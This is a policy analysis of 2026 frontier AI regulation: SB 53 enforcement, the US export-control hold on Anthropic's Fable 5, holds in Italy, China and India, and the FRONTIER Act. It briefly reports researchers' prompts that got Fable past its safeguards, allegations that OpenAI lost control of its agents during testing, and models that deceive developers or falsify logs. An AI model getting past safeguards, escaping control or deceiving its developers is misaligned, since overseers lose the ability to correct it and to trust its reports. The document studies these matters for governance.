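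*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California will make as it implements SB 53. The law gives no agency the power to write rules on the content of frameworks, so the choice falls to the Attorney General and the courts in lawsuits, or to the legislature.

### Whether general California law allows an injunction

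SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. An employee who has suffered retaliation can get a court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The statute has no similar clause for a company that publishes an empty framework or releases a model in breach of its own.

California's Unfair Competition Law might fill the gap. It prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets courts issue injunctions against them. California courts generally let plaintiffs "borrow" another statute by treating a breach of it as an unlawful practice under this law, and have done so even where the other statute gave the plaintiff no right to sue. On that basis, the Attorney General could ask a judge to bar Alder from releasing its model until it has done the testing it promised.

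The text of SB 53 supports this reading fairly well. Only the Attorney General may sue for the civil penalty, but the statute does not apply that restriction to other remedies. Under the closing provisions in AGORA's copy of the statute, its duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

A developer would answer that the legislature seems to have deliberately left an injunction clause out of SB 53's safety provisions. The bill has such a clause for whistleblowers, SB 1047 had one for safety duties the year before, and SB 53 was meant to be milder. The argument from the provision on cumulative remedies seems stronger, but the question is unsettled.

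California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may clarify how far the general law reaches. The Attorney General wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Digital Compliance Bureau, *California v. OpenAI*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

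One allegation is close to what SB 53 covers. The California Attorney General claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models safely, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, but under the Unfair Competition Law it can argue that the assurances were deceptive wherever the company made them. If the state wins an order that restricts how OpenAI tests its models, the order could delay future releases even without a claim under SB 53.

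Private groups are trying the same route. They cannot sue under SB 53, according to the National Law Review, but on 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, asking for an injunction. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. In 2023 California's highest court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, so the groups plausibly have standing. Persuading a judge to restrict five of the largest AI developers at once will be much harder. No ruling in either case is publicly known.

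### Amendments that would let SB 53 delay a model

Two amendments would be enough to make the filing requirement delay a release. The legislature would have to forbid release until 30 days after the developer files its report with the state, and let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce that ban. Two more amendments would make the delay depend on the quality of the report. The table gives rough estimates for each amendment, based on Alder's planned release on 20 August.

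| Amendment | Extra state staff | Extra time for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| No release until 30 days after filing a report with final test results | One clerk or fewer | 20 days |
| Express power for the Attorney General to seek an injunction | Two or three lawyers | None, if Alder obeys |
| A definition of an adequate report, with power to update it | Two or three specialists | A few days of writing |
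| An office that can reject an inadequate report within the 30 days | About 12 reviewers | Another 20 days after a rejection |

The ban has to cover the release itself. If the law only required a developer to publish its report 30 days before release, a developer that published late would have broken that rule and might owe $1 million, but releasing the model would not clearly be unlawful.

Writing a power to grant injunctions into SB 53 would settle the argument about the Unfair Competition Law and make an order easier to get. California's highest court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government body seeks to enforce a measure that specifically provides for injunctions, and will probably win the case, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Alder would then have to show that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.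 California judges can issue a temporary order within days and normally hold a full hearing within about three weeks, so 30 days should be long enough for the state to act.

The definition of an adequate report would address the problem with Alder's two pages. It could require the results of each test, enough about the method for another expert to judge it, and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Someone would have to revise the definition as testing improves. Bullock analyses a federal discussion draft that would let the Commerce Department set rules on the "minimum quality" of such documents. He doubts that any state agency could match the department's experience in writing such rules.

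The reviewers would be the main expense. Suppose developers file 40 reports a year and four specialists spend 15 working days each on every report. That takes 2,400 working days, or 11 people working 220 days a year. If the office rejects eight reports and spends half as long on the corrected versions, it needs a twelfth person. At $250,000 each, including overheads, the 12 reviewers would cost about $3 million a year.

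This funding pays for people to read reports, not to test models. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates models. California would also have to compete with AI companies for specialists. It already has at least one. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

Competitors often release models within weeks of each other, and a team of 12 could not keep up with the reports. Eight reports in one month would need 480 working days, twice what the team has. The law should therefore let a developer release a model if the office hasn't answered within 30 days, even though some reports would go unread. Otherwise California could end up with a backlog like the EPA's, and with a constitutional problem if a court treated releasing a model as speech.

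California could save money by having private auditors check the reports. Bullock is sceptical of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they will in Illinois. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble unless a regulator licenses them and sets minimum requirements. To regulate auditors properly, a state would need many of the specialists it would need to check the reports itself.

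The main burden on Alder would be delay. Having to include its final test results would move the release to 9 September, as in the previous section, and postpone about $27 million in sales. If the office rejected the report on 4 September, Alder took ten days to correct it and the office had 15 days to check the new version, the release would move to 29 September. That would bring the total delay to 40 days and postpone about $55 million in sales. Alder could avoid much of this by finishing its tests in July, but then the tests might not cover changes it made to the model in August.

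A much simpler amendment would need no reviewers. Developers can now publish a change to their framework up to 30 days after making it. The legislature could instead require that a change that weakens a safeguard take effect only 30 days after publication. Alder could then no longer drop its two weeks of outside testing just before a release. But companies would have even more reason to promise very little in the first place, as xAI's deletion of its numbers suggests.

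Even with all of these changes, California would judge the quality of the report, not the safety of the model. If Alder filed a thorough and accurate report showing that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the office would have to accept the report as adequate. Similarly, the Forest Service could have approved the ski resort after predicting the loss of every deer. Alder could release the model after 30 days, unless the legislature had also brought back the release standard that Newsom vetoed.

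## Models that governments have held back

Several governments have delayed or withdrawn AI models without a frontier AI law. The US Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market in June 2026, and Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection law. China requires public chatbots to pass a security review before launch. In 2024, India told companies to ask for permission before releasing models, then withdrew the instruction two weeks later.

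| Case | Legal basis | Trigger | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Export control law | A report of a way around Fable's safeguards | 19 days for Fable | Commerce dropped the licence requirement |
| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | None made public | A preview for the government | Weeks, by OpenAI's forecast | OpenAI planned to widen access gradually |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | A data leak and missing privacy notices | 28 days | OpenAI met a list of conditions |
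| Ernie Bot, China, 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Every public launch needs clearance | 168 days from unveiling | The regulator cleared it |
| AI models in general, India, 2024 | An advisory citing internet law | A chatbot's answer about the prime minister | 14 days, with no known hold | The ministry replaced the advisory |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. This alarmed the Trump administration, which had until then opposed most AI regulation. The president was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis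 by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Those partners get the model before the public does.

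Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, takes part. It finishes its safety tests on 10 August and gives the government the finished model for the full 30 days. Trusted partners get it on 9 September. If they have it to themselves for two weeks, the public release moves from 20 August to 23 September, a delay of 34 days. Alder could shorten the delay by handing over an earlier version. Because the scheme is voluntary, it could also decline to take part or release the model before the 30 days are over.

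Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only section 3, which covers voluntary review. Another clause preserves all existing legal powers of federal agencies, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence.

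On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the two models "until further notice", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

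The letter's restriction applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, but not to Americans. When Fable had been on sale for three days, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to switch off both models for everyone. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

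Under the silent-regulator test, this licence requirement is prior approval. If Commerce had never answered an application, Anthropic could never have lawfully served a foreign customer. The penalties were also far more serious than those in the state AI laws. US export control law allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, so a company can't treat a breach as a business expense.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

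Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published a competing account. If the claim is correct, the order removed a model over something attackers could already do with rival models. The officials' fear may still have been reasonable, since one technique for getting past a safeguard may lead to a more harmful one, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from accessing Mythos.

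The government may have had other motives. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw, though its sources are anonymous. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

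### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but this was the first to impose a worldwide ban on serving foreigners.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

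Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the second ground, given what the models could reportedly do. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about a few countries' spies to restrict every foreigner. It also points out that Commerce concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

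The legal argument depends on whether giving someone access to Fable counts as releasing the model to them. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model.

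Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the answers starts to look like access to the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, with difficulty, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program inside the United States as releasing the source code. The comparison seems persuasive for a single user asking a few questions, but less so for an organised campaign asking millions.

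Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Export controls are harder to challenge in court than an environmental permit, because Congress has exempted export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers, and that Fable's output counts as "informational materials", which a related law protects from such controls. No ruling is publicly known, and the court may never have to decide the case, because the government lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

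Legion's case also raises the problem of prior restraint. Lutnick's order had neither the short deadline nor the prompt court review that *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film case discussed earlier, requires of a censor. If a court treated a model's answers as speech, the order would be hard to defend.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the public notice process for controls on emerging technology and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

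### How the hold ended

Anthropic and the government talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let trusted partners listed in an annex use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter also recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and on releases of the models. For a few days, the more dangerous version was available while Fable, the safer one, stayed offline. This makes sense if the concern was who could use the model, because the government could check a list of companies but not hundreds of millions of users.

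Commerce removed the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the decision on X.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's experts thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had considered inadequate.

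The settlement also covered future models. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic promised to give government testers access, before broad release, to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It thereby became the first committed participant in a voluntary scheme that was ten days old when the order arrived.

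In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complains that this order met none of those criteria. Bullock objects that the government had to improvise with laws not designed for AI, and calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" without due process for the company. He does not take a position on whether the controls were wise.

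### What the administration's approach amounts to

On 26 June, the day Mythos became partly available again, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to widen access within weeks.

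No official cited a law requiring OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start small. But it received the request while a government order was keeping its main competitor's best model offline, and few companies in that position would have considered the request entirely optional.

The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and on 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others to review a draft of the written framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that developers would voluntarily submit models for testing, probably 30 days before public release, and that the framework might also determine which businesses get early access. The White House had not yet said how the tests would work or what would happen to models that did badly. Reviews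 continued after the summer, including the review of a forthcoming OpenAI model that Sam Altman praised in September.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This fairly describes how the most capable models reached the market in June, when one company needed a licence and another released its model to a list that officials had seen. It describes the law less accurately, because a developer that gave the NSA its model for 30 days and heard nothing could legally release it on day 31, and one that refused to take part could release it sooner.

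Developers' expectations have changed because Commerce has shown that it will use export controls against a model within three days of its release, and no court has ordered it to stop. A cautious company will therefore want some sign of government approval before it launches a model, even though the law does not require one. No second export order against a model is publicly known, possibly because companies now check with the government before launching.

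This informal system has drawbacks. The threshold for a covered model is classified, so a developer must ask the government whether its model qualifies. Nobody has published criteria for passing. A company on bad terms with the administration can't be sure that officials will treat its model like a competitor's, and if they ask it to wait, it has no decision to appeal. But the system is quick, which matters when a model can find flaws in bank software, and a formal rule on hacking ability might have taken a year to write.

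### The September accord and its December deadlines

The voluntary accord that Trump reached with developers on 29 September covers how companies supervise their models and doesn't require them to delay any release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points cover internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review progress.

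Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. It also had no dates until administration officials met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out what they agreed.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
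| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The commitments don't set a date for the auditor to finish, or require the company to hold back a model until then. But an auditor hired in December could start work a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, and the companies will have less reason to complain about the cost of audits if they are already paying for them.

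### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked a frontier model three years before Lutnick did. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets national authorities temporarily limit data processing. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT's Italian users the next day.

Ten days before the order, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages, and did not tell people how it was using their information. The last objection is unusual among these cases because it made a missing disclosure one of the legal grounds for taking a model away.

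In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI posted a notice about its use of data for training, gave people a way to object and added an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Italian hold lasted nine days longer than the one on Fable, but for the last two weeks OpenAI knew what it had to do. The conditions had little to do with catastrophic risk, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have met them if it had an adequate privacy notice.

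### China's filing system

China has the most developed system of approval before release, although its rules call it a filing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, anyone offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

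The Chinese word for this kind of filing, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record, and Chinese law has a different word for a permit. The older rules on recommendation algorithms, which the measures refer to, let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. For chatbots, the regulator has turned the filing into a requirement for prior approval. A company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the documents and tests the model before sending the application to Beijing. The company can't open the service to the public until it has clearance, even if the regulator never answers.

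A technical standard issued in early 2024 sets out the tests a model must pass. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrets. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

China could set a numerical pass mark, despite the immature testing methods that worried California's expert group, partly because it was mainly testing whether chatbots refuse to discuss banned subjects. An official can check that immediately, which isn't possible for a question such as whether a chatbot would deceive its developer in six months.

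Waiting times are hard to establish because the regulator publishes the names of cleared services but not their application dates. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, when the first group of services received clearance. The gap was 168 days, but the measures had been in force for only the last 16, and Baidu spent some of the time improving the product. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear, and passed the second time after a process that took months.

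By the end of 2024, the regulator had cleared 302 services. Companies that build an app on a cleared model can use a simpler registration with the provincial office, so the regulator does not have to retest the model for every product.

Governments can also delay approval for reasons unrelated to the model. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on Chinese iPhones had stalled at the regulator, and linked the delay to the trade dispute between China and the United States. Because China's system requires approval, the regulator could hold the features back by not acting on the application. Under a notify-and-wait rule, it would have had to find an objection before the deadline.

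The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer can therefore use a model that regulators have not cleared internally, including to develop the model's successor, just as Alder could during a hold on release.

### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and posted the answer online. A minister replied that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indians AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

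Read literally, the advisory required prior approval for almost every AI model, since developers themselves warn that their models are unreliable. It did not explain how to apply, what the government would examine or when it would answer. Its legal basis was also weak. It cited India's Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules on the duties of online platforms, neither of which provides for licensing AI models. Start-ups protested, and within days the minister said the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups.

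The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version no longer asked companies to get permission and instead told them to label unreliable output. No model is publicly known to have waited for permission during the 14 days between the two versions. The episode suggests that a government can demand approval quickly, but companies cannot apply for it until there is an office, a form and a test.

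### What officials learned, and from whom

Outside China, developers' mandatory filings did little to prompt any of these holds. Amazon's researchers were not acting under a disclosure law when they found the way around Fable's safeguards, and a US company took the concern directly to senior officials. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the finding, because the law counts getting past a safeguard as a critical safety incident only if something worse follows, such as a death or a catastrophic harm.

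Anthropic had also warned, when it launched Fable, that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such techniques. The government left the model on sale after that warning and withdrew it after seeing one specific demonstration. A general warning that safeguards are imperfect gives officials little to act on, because it is true of every model. The September accord followed similar outside pressure. It came after the attack on Hugging Face, and on the day of the signing the New York Times published a report based on internal OpenAI emails about ignored security warnings.

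However, the hold on Fable did produce information. While the model was offline, Anthropic reran the Amazon tests on at least eight other models, let CAISI examine both sets of safeguards and promised earlier access to future models. This was information-forcing in the original sense described in the first section, because Anthropic lost money every day until it satisfied the officials.

SB 53 requires a developer that releases a frontier model to summarise its risk assessment for the public, but no comparable rule required the government to summarise its own assessment when it withdrew a model. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter of 12 June, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw.

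## How the 2026 US federal bills combine disclosure and approval

None of the frontier AI bills proposed in Congress in 2026 had become law by early December. The main ones start from disclosure duties like California's and add a federal power to stop a dangerous model. If the government doesn't respond, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release its model, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait for approval.

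### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft combined disclosure duties with licensed private verifiers and would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, into law.

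It also contained a broad preemption clause that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the clause could displace several state laws, including three on frontier developers. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it worse than having no federal law.

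The six sponsors reworked the draft for seven weeks and narrowed the preemption clause. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In the sponsors' announcement, Trahan promised protection from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and the bill accordingly has no waiting period.

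### What the July bill would require of Alder

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, has had $4 billion in revenue and spent $3 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would be a "large" developer because it exceeds the thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over that period.

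Most of Alder's duties would resemble those in the state laws. It would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, send summaries of its internal-use risks to the government every three months, and publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a model. Alder could still post the report and release the model on the same day, 20 August.

The bill also copies New York's rule that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The fine for breaking this rule would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. As in New York, the government would not need to approve the statement.

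The July bill goes further than SB 53 on the content of frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for what frameworks must cover, and would review those requirements every year. If they included specific details, a developer could no longer comply with a vague framework. But the bill sets no general limit on how dangerous a model may be when a company releases it.

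The bill would also require Alder to report more incidents, including theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft had already stopped requiring actual harm, but it didn't cover models that deceive their developers. The July bill added them. If Alder's falsified activity logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, its report would be due on 13 August, a week before the release.

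Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a breach would count as a separate violation. In the earlier example, Alder skipped two weeks of promised testing to bring forward about $19 million in sales. If a court treated the breach as lasting those two weeks, Alder could owe $14 million, which might well exceed its profit on the sales. The US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce these duties, a power that SB 53 doesn't expressly give California.

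### Independent verification organizations

The July bill would leave its closest oversight to private organizations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would check whether the developer has kept the promises in its framework, as an Illinois auditor does, and would also judge whether those promises are good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines that risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

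According to a Foundation for American Innovation article supporting the bill, the idea comes from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. The foundation expects verifiers to be rigorous because they would lose their licences for shoddy or biased work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that simply paying CAISI to run the tests wouldn't work because the tests don't exist yet.

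The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which could reward leniency. To counter this, the bill provides that a verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too risky, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers good reason to put every serious doubt in writing. The bill also requires annual audits for all large developers, but these auditors would not need a licence, so Bullock's earlier worry about auditors competing to be undemanding applies more strongly to them.

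A verifier must report at least every six months, but no report has to precede a release. Suppose Alder has grown large enough to need a verifier. The verifier reports in April that Alder's safeguards are adequate, but on 15 August it decides that the falsified logs have made this conclusion invalid. It must send a supplemental report within seven days, by 22 August, which is two days after the planned release. The model could be on sale during the next two weeks, as Alder has one week to describe its response and the verifier has another to give an opinion on it.

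If the verifier thinks the risk is both catastrophic and imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by 18 August, but it can't itself block the release. Under the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner, a federal or state attorney general could have asked a court to block deployment of a product that a verifier had found too dangerous. The July bill gives the decision to block deployment mainly to the Secretary.

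The bill also doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out a verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier must say whether that is enough. Commerce's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might allow a stricter duty, but that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers.

The verification duty would begin one year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. If the department took 180 days to write the rules and another three months to issue a licence, verification would become compulsory about 21 months after the bill became law. If it never issued a licence, the duty would never begin, so government inaction would delay oversight but not the model.

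### Emergency orders

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the same threshold for catastrophic harm as SB 53. Alder's falsified logs alone probably wouldn't meet that standard, but they might if the model had also shown that it could break into power stations.

Suppose the Secretary reaches that conclusion and serves a provisional order on Alder on 17 August. He would normally have to give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too urgent. Once served, the order would follow a timetable.

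| Step | Limit in the bill | Latest date for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Alder asks for a hearing | 10 days after the order | 27 August |
| The Secretary decides | 30 days after the request | 26 September |
| The provisional order lapses without a final one | At most 45 days after service | 1 October |
| A final order issued on 26 September lapses | 90 days | 25 December |

The Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new written finding based on current facts. A hold until 25 December would delay Alder's release by 127 days and postpone about $174 million in sales.

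If the Secretary did nothing, no order would stop the release, and an existing order would eventually expire. By contrast, an FDA clinical hold lasts until the agency lifts it, and the export controls on Fable 5 applied "until further notice". The Secretary would have to publish each final order with reasons, but could redact sensitive parts.

Unlike a waiting period before release, an emergency order could suspend a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the held model's outputs. This would prevent Alder's engineers from using the held model to produce training data for a successor and then releasing that successor instead.

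The penalty could be as high as $10 million a day, about seven times what Alder's model would earn, so a company would have little reason to pay it and keep violating the order. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. A court asked to enforce the order would have to do so without weighing irreparable harm, so a developer could not rely on the sort of argument that helped the Navy in *Winter*.

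Developers could reasonably object that courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If a judge treated releasing a model as speech, 45 days without ordinary review would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case. The decision would also rest with the Secretary, a political appointee who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

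### Which state rules would survive

The July bill's preemption clause covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, where these concern catastrophic risk. The clause is narrower than the June draft's ban on regulating AI development, but it has no end date, while the draft's ban would have lasted three years.

States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. The word "new" is ambiguous and might protect duties that states had already enacted, such as those in SB 53. But the clause also bars enforcement, which suggests that it covers existing laws, and the sponsors said they wanted a uniform national standard.

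A state licensing system would very probably be preempted, because the clause explicitly covers requirements to obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model. A release standard might survive, because a ban on releasing dangerous models is neither a disclosure duty nor an outside assessment. But if California revived the standard in SB 1047, the text would also leave room for a developer to argue that it is preempted, because another provision lets states regulate users of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers.

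General laws that don't target AI developers would stay in force, so California could probably continue its Unfair Competition Law case against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year before they had to publish a framework or commission an audit. If the clause covers SB 53, California could lose its power to enforce frameworks before the federal framework duty took effect. The federal duty to publish transparency reports would not be delayed.

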